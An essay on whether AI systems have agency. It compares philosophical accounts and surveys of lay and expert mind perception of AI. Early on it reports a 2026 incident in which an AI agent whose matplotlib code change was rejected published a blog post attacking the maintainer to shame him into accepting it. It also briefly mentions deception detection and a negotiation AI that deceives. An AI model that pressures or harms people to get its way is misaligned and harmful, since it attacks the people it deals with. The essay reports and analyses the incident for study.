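# Why laypeople and experts disagree about AI agency, and whose judgments match how AI systems behave

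## What does it mean to say that an AI system is an agent?

Agency is the capacity to plan and act toward goals. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have it, and about whether words such as "belief", "desire" and "intention" apply to such systems. Technical specialists often answer differently from the public. Most of the current dispute concerns large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act. In the industry, an "AI agent" is software that lets such a model carry out tasks over many steps. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on misaligned values in these products, describes the usual design: a language model makes the decisions, a memory stores context, and the model can call on tools such as search engines and databases. The term "AI agent" therefore describes how the software is built and does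 not settle whether it has agency.

An episode from February 2026 shows what is in dispute. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that the proposal was plainly AI-generated and that Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, claimed that Shambaugh rejected the proposal because he had decided AI agents were unwelcome, and accused him of gatekeeping.

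Shambaugh described the act in terms of goals, writing in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. His description implies that the agent wanted its change in the library, believed he had refused it because it came from an AI, and expected public embarrassment to change his mind.

The same act can also be described in terms of training and code, without saying that the system wanted anything. The account ran on OpenClaw, a program that *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes as a process on the user's own machine that manages sessions, tools and events and works with any language model. Timed reminders started it. It passed text to the model, including messages from GitHub and a personality file called SOUL.md. The anonymous operator later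 released that file, and Shambaugh's follow-up, in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduces it. Its lines include "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down". The operator had also told the system to blog frequently about its work. The model, which had learned from a great deal of human writing, including quarrels, produced text that fitted these inputs, and OpenClaw executed the commands in that text.

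(It is not certain that the software acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.)

Both descriptions fit what had happened by the time the post went up, but they suggest different things about what would come next. Someone who thinks in terms of goals might expect the agent to press its case by other means, or to attack the next maintainer who refused it. Someone who thinks in terms of code would expect its tone to depend on the text it was given, so that a changed file or a mild rebuke could end the hostility. The agent went on to post an apology, attacked nobody else, and kept submitting code to other projects. That seems to favour the code description only slightly, because a person who wanted code accepted and found that insults backfired might have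 done the same.

### Agency without experience

Neither description implies that the software felt slighted. Agency is separate from experience, the capacity to feel and sense (also called subjective experience or consciousness), and ordinary people seem to make the same distinction. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) is a much-cited study of mind perception, which is how people attribute mental capacities to other beings and things. According to the summary in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019), people tended to credit robots with memory, planning and thought, but not with fear, pain or pleasure.

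Most philosophical theories of belief and desire also allow a system to have them without being conscious. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly come to know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their cognitive machinery was the kind that produces consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel, however, counts a tendency toward certain conscious experiences as part of believing something, so a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system without feelings would want nothing. These are minority positions, but anyone who holds one of them cannot fully separate agency from consciousness.

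The distinction between consciousness and agency matters when reading surveys, because many ask about consciousness and people then cite them as evidence about whether AI systems have goals. A respondent who says that a chatbot feels nothing may still think that it plans.

### Three stances toward one machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work frames most of this debate, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, all of which apply to a chess computer.

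The physical stance predicts a chess computer's behavior from the laws of physics and the machine's material state, such as its circuits, voltages and heat. In principle this could predict every move, but nobody could work out a reply to the Queen's Gambit that way in practice. It is the right stance for predicting what happens when the computer's fan fails.

Taking the design stance means predicting the machine's behavior from how its makers built it and what they built it to do. Suppose the program searches six moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and plays toward the best score. Someone who knows this can predict that it will miss a trap that only shows on the seventh move.

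Taking the intentional stance means treating the machine as rational and as having beliefs and desires. If we assume that a chess computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen. This requires no knowledge of the code, and Dennett held that no other method could predict a chess computer's moves in practice. But the stance gives the wrong prediction for the seventh-move trap, which a player who wanted to win and saw the danger would avoid.

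The intentional stance is not useful for every system. Thellman and Ziemke point out that saying a thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen overnight adds no predictive power to the ordinary account of how a thermostat works.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* places language models with the chess computer or beyond it. Thinking of a model as a trained system, or as graphics cards and layers of a neural network, hardly helps a person trying to get useful work out of it. There is also less of a blueprint to consult, because developers train these models rather than program them for a task. This seems right about everyday use but too strong as a general claim. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that language models may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. Ascribing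 sensible goals to a model would not lead anyone to expect that, but knowing how models learn might. If technical training gives specialists an advantage anywhere, this is one place it should.

### Three questions that studies run together

Thellman and Ziemke distinguished three questions to clarify research on robots, but their distinctions apply to chatbots with little change. The attribution question is what mental states people ascribe to a machine when they describe it or predict its behavior. The belief question is whether people think the machine really has those states. The reality question is whether it does have them.

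People can describe something in mental terms without believing that it has a mind. Viewers readily say that Donald Duck is angry with Chip and Dale for stealing his popcorn, but no viewer thinks that a drawing has a mental life. Shambaugh used mental terms for a machine when he wrote of software facing "an obstacle to its goals". We can't tell from the phrase whether he meant it literally, and even if he did, that would not show that the software had goals.

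Researchers have nonetheless treated people's beliefs about whether a robot has a mind as evidence of whether they take the intentional stance toward it. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers manipulated participants' beliefs about their opponent's nature and concluded that participants did not take the intentional stance toward a robot. But a person can predict a robot's behaviour from its "aims" without believing that it has a mind. Direct questions such as "Does the robot know where the box is?" are also ambiguous, because people may think they are about how to describe the robot or about what robots really are. In one study that Thellman and Ziemke cite, respondents could say that a robot "knew" a box's location or that it "identified" the location, and they preferred the non-mental word. In another, people denied that a robot had a mind after describing its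 behaviour in mental terms.

The separation between describing something in mental terms and believing it has a mind is less clear for chatbots than for cartoon characters. Viewers of Donald Duck know they are watching fiction, but someone who says in earnest that a chatbot is trying to please its user isn't playing along with a fiction, so it is harder to hold that the speaker doesn't believe it. Thellman and Ziemke also claimed that people's beliefs about a machine's real nature make no difference to how they predict its behavior, but in 2019 they based this on an absence of evidence either way.

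### What agency requires

There is no agreed answer to whether AI systems are really agents, partly because philosophers disagree about what would make an answer true. Three kinds of account matter most for AI.

**Interpretationism** holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in the right way. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In the more exact version that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave in 2025, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from this version in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

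Many AI systems easily pass this test. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town in which language models controlled the residents. One resident's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, they argue, little connects that day's many conversations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, draw a similar conclusion from how models use language. Models can coin new names for new things, which is much easier to explain if they have beliefs and intentions than if they only pass on meanings from human texts.

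The usual complaint is that this standard is too low, because if predictability is enough, a thermometer has beliefs. Dennett replied that ascribing beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and a thermometer fails that condition. David Chalmers accepts the low standard but, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the models quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He grants elsewhere that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has these too. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that the claim is uninteresting if such simple systems qualify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more practical problem. A change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and a description of a situation readily prompts a model to play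 a role. An interpreter may then find several sets of beliefs in one model and no obvious reason to call any of them the model's own.

Ward reports a common view in philosophy that agency is the capacity for intentional action, and that an action is intentional when the agent's own mental states cause it. *What are large language models doing* (Frankish, 2024) gives the everyday example of asking a question, which we do because we want to know something and believe that our hearer may know it. On this account, an agent must have something inside it that plays the part of the belief or the desire, so predicting a system's behavior well from the outside is not enough to show that it is an agent.

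In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) says that a state causes an action, in the sense needed here, when it makes the difference to that action: without the state the system would not have acted, and with it the system would also have acted in other, similar circumstances. One could test this on the matplotlib agent by deleting "Don't stand down" from its file, replaying the rejection many times, and checking whether the attack disappears. One could then restore the line, change the reviewer and the project, and check whether the attack persists. For systems that keep their goals in text files, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that such sentences are the best candidates for desires, because the software gives them that role.

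A bare language model has no such file, so the argument is about its internal workings. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, argue that these models meet key conditions from several leading theories of what it takes for an inner state to represent something. List cites work that found individual units in a model tracking place and date. But representing where Paris is does not amount to intending anything, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that meaningful speech needs. On the causal account, then, judging whether a given model is an agent requires evidence about its internal workings, and the answer could differ between models.

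The most demanding accounts of agency require a system to have goals of its own. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane writes that a thermostat regulates temperature and a book refers to things, but neither has that as its goal, because the goals belong to people. Cochrane grants that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but argues that these depend on a final goal supplied by humans, just as a footballer's aim of running past a defender means nothing apart from the aim of scoring. Living things, in Cochrane's view, generate their own final goals because their mental activity grows out of keeping themselves alive. Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about moral responsibility in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that a model's outputs have only a borrowed meaning, that the model does not own them as commitments, and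 that the randomness in how it picks words is not choice.

On these accounts, no current language model is an agent, however well anyone can predict its behavior. Their weak point is the demand for independence. Humans did not choose the evolution and upbringing that gave them their aims, and List observes that if freedom required control over everything that shaped one's preferences, nobody would be free. Cochrane appeals to life to try to explain why inherited human aims count and installed ones do not. Whether this succeeds depends on whether self-maintenance makes a goal one's own, which is still disputed.

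Cochrane and an interpretationist could agree on everything an AI system will do next week, including any unexpected sub-goals it will pursue, and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Some of the disagreement between experts and the public may be of this kind.

### Prediction as the test

Deciding whose judgments are better requires a standard that does not assume any of these accounts is correct. The workable standard is to count a judgment about an AI system as accurate to the extent that people can use it to correctly predict what the system will do in new situations.

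The word "new" matters because almost any story can be made to fit an act after the fact, as both stories about the matplotlib post do. A useful test is one where rival descriptions give different predictions beforehand. Thellman and Ziemke recommend the false-belief task from child psychology, in which an agent sees an object in one place and someone moves it while the agent is not looking. Observers who predict from the agent's belief will expect it to go to the old place, while those who predict from the facts will expect it to go to the new one. For language models, Smolin and Wilder have built a related statistical test of whether a degree of belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicts the rest.

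The standard also defines two common charges, over-attribution and under-attribution. Over-attribution means seeing more agency in a system than its behaviour supports, for instance by expecting it to keep pursuing an aim that it drops as soon as the wording changes. Under-attribution is the opposite mistake, such as assuming that a system will stop at an obstacle when it finds a way round. Anthropomorphism, or ascribing human traits to something that is not human, is an error by this standard only when it leads to wrong expectations.

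An obvious objection is that a false assumption can yield accurate predictions. Navigators, for example, can find their way by treating the stars as points on a great rotating sphere, although no such sphere exists. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that even if a model's words refer to things through a mapping between its inner states and the world, it does not follow that the model performs the mapping intentionally.

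The interpretationist replies that the comparison with the sphere fails. The celestial sphere is supposed to be a solid object, so predictions that assume it could succeed even if it did not exist. On this view, being a believer just is being predictable in this way, so once the predictions succeed, there is no further question of whether the system is a believer. Many people, including List, find this too quick. List's weaker reply is easier to accept. It treats predictive and explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as its definition, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. We have no such evidence for the celestial sphere, because astronomy works better without it. If someone could predict an AI system as well from its code alone, we would also lose this reason to say that it has goals. The mere existence of a low-level description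 is not enough, since humans can also be described in terms of neurons.

Someone who thinks that agency requires life or commitment won't be satisfied by any of this, and the predictive standard can't be used to refute them. It also can't be used to determine whether a system has experiences, because a system that felt nothing might behave exactly like one that felt something.

### Which experts

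The word "expert" covers people who know different things. Machine-learning engineers know how developers build and train models, which is design-stance knowledge. Their field also uses "agent" in a broad sense. The standard textbook, by Russell and Norvig, describes AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, and an engineer who calls a program an agent may mean only that it does these two things. Roboticists know about machines with sensors and motors, and those who work on human-robot interaction also study how people respond to robots.

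Safety researchers can hardly avoid the intentional stance when they look for deception and other dangerous conduct, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, a system with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. Regularly taking this stance could make them better at noticing goals, or too quick to see goals that aren't there. Psychologists of mind perception are experts on how people make these judgments, but may not be experts on AI systems. Philosophers know what each account of agency requires and where it fails, but may never have trained a model.

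A survey that pools these groups can therefore produce an average that describes none of them. The line between specialist and layperson depends on training, so someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day but has never studied how it works is a layperson. That person may still have seen more of the chatbot's behaviour than many of the philosophers have.

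## How much agency do laypeople see in AI systems?

When researchers ask about agency and experience separately, laypeople usually say AI systems have some ability to plan and pursue goals but almost no ability to feel. How much agency they report depends heavily on the question, and some of the most quoted survey figures measure experience rather than agency.

### Measuring mind perception

This research follows the pattern of a 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner. They showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about a range of mental capacities, such as whether each entity could feel afraid. They then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. People who thought an entity could feel fear tended to think it could also feel pain, and those who thought it could plan tended to think it could also remember and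 think. But entities rated high on feeling were not always rated high on thinking, so the researchers needed two dimensions, experience and agency, to describe the answers. Other psychologists have since proposed one, three or five dimensions, though work on robots has supported the two-dimensional structure.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the 2007 survey placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience. The 2025 study applied the method to 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. The participants were 975 US adults, recruited and paid through the website Prolific. Each saw about half of the entities, with an image and a two-sentence description of each. Two questions measured agency by asking how far the entity can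 "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more, about pain and pleasure, measured experience. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged each pair of answers.

On agency, the AI systems scored from 22 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. ChatGPT and the two other chatbots scored near the middle of this range. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. On experience, the AI systems scored from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from the rock's.

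These numbers are easier to interpret as a ranking than as amounts, and even the ranking is odd in places. Cicero's agency score was statistically level with a toddler's but clearly below an ant's, so participants seem to have ranked the ant above the toddler. The self-control question may explain part of this, since toddlers have little self-control. The descriptions probably mattered too. Participants read that ants build nests together and defend their colony, whereas the description of chickens, which scored lowest of the animals, mentioned laying eggs and social hierarchies. Many participants were unfamiliar with several of the AI systems, so they had little information about them beyond a picture and two sentences. Cicero's score of 39 partly reflects participants having been told that it can negotiate and deceive.

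AgentGPT, an early program that breaks an instruction into subtasks and carries them out, was the system in the study most similar to today's AI agents. Participants attributed slightly more agency to it than to ChatGPT. People who have since watched an AI agent work for hours might answer differently.

The robots, descriptions and questions all changed between the two surveys, so the results don't show that the public has become more sceptical since 2007, when the robot scored near a child.

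The same chatbot scores much higher when people rate it on a different list of capacities. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, each from 1 to 100. Ten of these made up what the researchers call intelligence, including planning, deciding, reasoning, memory, communication and knowing. ChatGPT averaged 59 on these and 12 on the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt.

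One likely reason that 59 is so far above the scores Ladak and colleagues found is that a chatbot visibly communicates and appears to know things, which people can grant without thinking that it has any goals. Another is that Colombatto and colleagues asked only about ChatGPT, while participants in the other study also rated humans, animals and kitchen plates, and so could compare a chatbot with these. Nobody has separated the effects of these two differences. The lower scores are the better guide to how much agency laypeople see, because they come from a question about making plans and working towards goals, which is a closer measure of agency.

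Ladak and colleagues also asked how morally responsible each entity would be for causing harm, and how wrong it would be for it to harm a person. On these questions, a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software scored highest of the AI systems, at 55, about level with a chimpanzee. Cicero, which ranked first on agency, scored above only the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero. People therefore do not assign responsibility simply in proportion to the planning they see. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of the harm a system could cause may also matter.

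### Choosing between two descriptions of a robot

Another way to study attribution is to show people behaviour and ask how they would explain it. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues built a questionnaire called the InStance Test. It has 34 picture stories, each made of three photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot. In one story, iCub is playing cards. When its opponent looks away, iCub leans toward his cards and then returns to its place. Below the pictures is a slider with a mental explanation at one end (iCub was trying to cheat) and a mechanical one at the other (iCub was briefly unbalanced). The slider starts in the middle, and scores run from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

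The first 106 participants, all Italian speakers, averaged 40.7, a mild preference for mechanical explanations. But among the 89 who had no familiarity with robots, individual answers clustered toward the two ends of the slider. Averages for single stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of those 89 participants, 27 (about 30%) averaged above 50, meaning they leaned toward mental explanations overall.

Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance toward a robot, partly because the average score was significantly above zero. That is weak evidence, because the scale has no negative values and any move toward the mental end raises the average. The wide spread between stories is better evidence, since it suggests that people will describe the same robot as a mechanism in one scene and as a creature with wishes in another.

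There is also no score for a human to compare with 40.7. The researchers tried to make a version with a person in place of iCub, but participants found it strange because people don't usually explain a person's movements by the calibration of motors. The researchers also wrote both sentences for every story, so a score depends on both what people think of robots and how well each sentence fits the pictures.

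Stories seem to score higher when the picture shows the robot with one person. Grouped by the number of humans, the published story scores average about 54 for the 11 stories with one human, 35 for the 21 in which the researchers counted none, and 29 for the two with two humans, so company alone is not enough. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together statistically. These split into a group where iCub interacts with a human, which averaged 50.8, and a group where it is alone, which averaged 30.6. A person in the scene may give the robot something to want or misunderstand, or it may be easier to write a convincing sentence about the robot's mind when it is in a card game than when it is by itself.

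Datteri (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*. The InStance Test and similar questionnaires cover only mental states such as beliefs and desires. They omit the other half of Dennett's intentional stance, the assumption that the system will act rationally on those states. Beliefs and desires can't be used to predict what a system will do without some assumption about how they lead to action.

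Datteri's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. Suppose two people both say it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. One assumes it will do whatever is most sensible given that desire and belief. The other assumes it follows fixed rules, such as turning toward whichever room it believes the dock is in, and other rules that may make it slow down or turn in a circle and stop. They would give the same answers on a questionnaire about mental states, and both would expect the robot to head for the kitchen, but in other situations they could expect quite different things. Likewise, a pedestrian's belief that a driverless car does not want to hurt anyone is no reason to step into the road unless the pedestrian also thinks the car will act on that desire.

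This objection seems right, and it matters especially if the aim is to find out whose judgments about AI are accurate. Someone who says that iCub was trying to cheat may expect it to peek again the next time its opponent looks away, but the test does not measure that expectation. Adding a question about rationality would not fully solve the problem, because Dennett declined to define the term and people may disagree about which action is rational. Datteri also leaves open whether many laypeople think of robots as both having desires and following fixed rules, which would need a separate study.

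The test may also fail to separate mental from mechanical descriptions. In one story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. In the supposedly mechanical description, iCub tracked her hand. Datteri points out that tracking a hand arguably requires an inner representation of where the hand is, which is close to a mental state.

A better test might adapt an experiment on infants. In a 1995 study that Datteri describes, one-year-olds watched a ball travel around an obstacle to reach a point on the other side. When the experimenters took the obstacle away, the infants were more surprised if the ball still made the detour than if it went straight, even though they had seen the detour before. They seem to have expected the ball to take the sensible route to its goal. An adult version could show a robot going around a box to reach its charger, remove the box, and ask people to draw the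 robot's next path. Like the false-belief task that Thellman and Ziemke recommend, this would measure people's expectations directly.

### How many people think AI is already sentient?

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the longest-running survey of US opinion on these questions. Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) reported its 2021 and 2023 waves, which had 3,500 participants in total. In 2023, about one in five US adults thought some existing AI was sentient, around two in five thought none was, and nearly as many were not sure. Only 10% said ChatGPT was sentient.

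The survey defined sentience for participants as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". The one-in-five figure is therefore about experience, not agency.

A later wave, from November and December 2024, gave similar results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. A change of two or three points from 2023 could easily be chance in a sample of that size. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, collected another wave in 2025.

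In 2024 the researchers also put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, using the site's representative-sample option. Only 11% said that sentient AI existed, 64% said it did not and 25% were not sure. The Prolific group also scored about five points lower on the survey's 100-point index of mind perception, which combines ratings of thinking and rationality with ratings of feelings. The group was better educated and had more experience with AI, but these differences do not explain the gap. People with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, which should have raised the Prolific group's score.

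Both Ladak et al. and Colombatto et al. recruited participants through Prolific, so their participants' scores may be somewhat lower than those of the US public as a whole. Recruitment is much less likely to explain the large gap between agency and experience, because the gap appears within the same participants and is far bigger than five points.

### Two findings about consciousness that seem to conflict

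In 2024 the University of Waterloo publicised a survey of 300 US residents under the headline "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes". In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports five experiments with 3,455 participants, Ladak and Caviola found that people attribute about as much consciousness to even the most advanced AI as to an ant. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because participants answered different questions about different systems.

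The 300 residents rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). About a third chose 1. The headline figure for people who attribute conscious experiences to ChatGPT includes everyone else, even anyone who chose 2.

Colombatto and colleagues used the same scale a year later and published more of the distribution. In their study, 43% chose 1, so 57% gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious. But the median was 6, so half of the participants answered 6 or lower, and the other half must have averaged a little over 40 to bring the mean to 21.5. If the researchers had drawn the line at the middle of the scale, they could have used the same answers to report that most people say ChatGPT isn't conscious.

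The labels at the ends of the scale, "clearly has" and "clearly does not have", add to the confusion because they prompt people to report how sure they are. A participant who answers 6 may mean that ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious, or that it is slightly conscious. A comparison with an ant is instead about how much consciousness a system has. A person could be 95% sure that ChatGPT has none and also think that, if it had any, it would have a lot.

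Ladak and Caviola got the ant comparison by asking participants to imagine meeting future systems that no one could tell apart from humans in behaviour, appearance or function. For current systems, the better comparison is the rock in the study by Ladak and colleagues, where every AI system scored far below an ant on experience. The ant-level rating is striking mainly for being so low, since people gave it to a machine much more humanlike than any chatbot.

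The results consistently show that most people think ChatGPT probably feels nothing, many of them won't rule it out completely, and a minority take the possibility seriously. When the options are yes, no and not sure, as in AIMS, a small group says yes. A 100-point scale lets people express a slight doubt that ChatGPT feels nothing, which can then be reported in a headline as a belief that it has feelings.

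Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. Ladak and Caviola found many very low and many very high ratings for the more advanced imagined systems. Ratings rose when experts endorsed the system's consciousness, when participants formed an emotional connection with it, and when it had a physical body. They rose most when the story described a human gradually turning into the AI while keeping their memories. In the ChatGPT study, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings, while frequent use of ordinary chatbots made no detectable difference. It isn't clear whether companion apps change people's minds or attract people who already think this way.

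### Which attributions go with trust?

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT also rely on it more. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its quality.

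When the advice disagreed with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. After controlling for intelligence ratings, those who rated its capacity for experience higher switched slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness had a weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. This counts against the common worry that people who think a chatbot is conscious will follow it too readily, at least for factual questions. The researchers note that emotional capacities might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

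People's reported trust in ChatGPT did not match their behavior. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25. A survey that asked only about trust would have suggested that believing AI is conscious makes people rely on it more.

The advice was right 62% of the time, and participants were right 63% of the time before they saw it. Switching so often left their accuracy essentially unchanged. People who thought ChatGPT was highly intelligent were therefore giving its advice more weight than it deserved, and the accuracy of the advice had no detectable effect on how often they followed it. The study cannot show that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent caused the switching, because people who already trusted it may have rated its intelligence higher for that reason.

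### Fear of misuse and fear of AI acting on its own

People's worries are a less direct sign of how much agency they see in AI. The largest recent survey found more worry about what people will do with AI than about AI turning against people. If the public thought of AI systems mainly as agents with their own aims, one might expect a lot of worry about the latter.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published the first results of its Public Record survey in June 2026. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally, and how worried they were. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going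 rogue".

People fear misuse more than AI acting on its own, but the difference may not be large. The published summary gives no percentage for AI going rogue, but each harm on the list caused at least a quarter of respondents some concern, and none outside the top three worried a majority. The figures for going rogue, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism must therefore all lie between a quarter and a half. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI risk, but it also reported that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, which suggests that it did not publish only flattering results.

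These answers are weak evidence about agency in any case. Someone may think that AI systems have goals but expect them to be harmless, or may think that today's systems have none and still fear later ones. The survey does show that many people think AI is highly capable. Three-quarters said that it does research at least as well as a human, and 44% said the same about service and support. But these ratings don't show that people see agency in AI, since someone can think that a system is very good at research without thinking that it wants to find anything out.

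## What do specialists believe, and where do they differ from the public?

AI researchers and the US public make similar forecasts about when AI systems might start to feel anything, though the public is more likely to think they never will. The two groups also differ on whether existing systems have goals and desires, on which jobs require feelings, and on regulation. But on most of these questions, researchers disagree with each other nearly as much as with the public.

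The main evidence is a May 2024 survey in which 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults answered the same questions, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). Most of the questions were about subjective experience rather than agency, and the answers predate current models.

The researchers had all published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal. Most worked at universities and many were PhD students, so the results are little evidence of what people who build the most advanced models think. Only 6% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not minds or consciousness, which makes it less likely that people with strong views about machine consciousness replied at a higher rate. The public sample came from Prolific, whose users are somewhat less likely than other Americans to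 think that sentient AI exists.

### Forecasts about experience

Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience broadly, to include seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. About half of the respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and would exist in 2034 and 2100. The median estimates were 1%, 25% and 70% among researchers, and 5%, 30% and 60% among the public.

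The other respondents instead named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median year for 50% was 2050 among both researchers and the public. To combine the two halves of the survey, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and found the year at which it crossed 50%. These years did not differ significantly between the two groups.

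The groups did differ on the chance that AI will never have experience, which the median researcher put at 10% and the median member of the public at 25%. Even so, the public was no less open than researchers to the idea that some AI systems already have experience.

Respondents also guessed each group's median forecast for 2034. Researchers guessed 53% on average for the public, whose actual median was 30%. The public guessed 48% for researchers, whose actual median was 25%. Both groups also guessed too high for their own side, but each expected the other to be more confident that machines with feelings were coming. The actual medians differed by only five points, so the public in this sample was not much more credulous about AI consciousness than researchers were.

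Wording made more difference to these forecasts than expertise did. When Dreksler and colleagues asked some of the researchers about AI that can experience pain and suffering, the median probability for 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. That 30-point drop was three times the gap between researchers and the public, though some drop makes sense because a system could see colours without being able to suffer.

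In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious. Asked about future systems, 39% leaned toward consciousness and 27% leaned against it. Like the AI researchers, the philosophers mostly agreed about existing systems but were divided over future ones.

### Goals, desires and intentions

One question near the start of the survey, before the detailed definition of experience, does bear on agency. For each of eight mental capacities, respondents chose the earliest year in which at least one AI system would be more likely than not to have it. The options were 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, and never. The table gives the share who chose 2024 and the share who chose never for five of the capacities.

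| Capacity | Already in 2024: researchers | Already in 2024: public | Never: researchers | Never: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having and acting on desires and preferences | 26% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Forming intentions and freely making decisions | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Achieving goals in a wide variety of environments | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perceiving and being aware of the world | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
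| Feeling positive or negative states, such as pleasure or pain | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |

Researchers were nearly twice as likely as the public to say that some existing system had desires and acted on them. The public was more likely to say that some system could achieve goals in many environments. Both differences are too large to be chance in samples of this size. Only one person in ten in each group said that some existing system had intentions. So neither group consistently saw more agency in AI than the other.

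The items' labels probably affected these answers. Dreksler and colleagues labelled the item about achieving goals "Intelligence", so some people may have meant only that AI is clever. They labelled the item about intentions "Free will", and its description covered both forming intentions and deciding freely. Someone who thought that a chatbot forms intentions but that its training determines its decisions would have had to say no. The 10% figure therefore probably underestimates how many people think AI has intentions.

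Respondents may also have had different machines in mind. The question was whether any AI system had the capacity, so a researcher could have been thinking of a game-playing program that learns to maximise its score, while a layperson was probably thinking of ChatGPT. This might explain part of the difference over desires, but the survey can't show how much because respondents didn't have to name a system.

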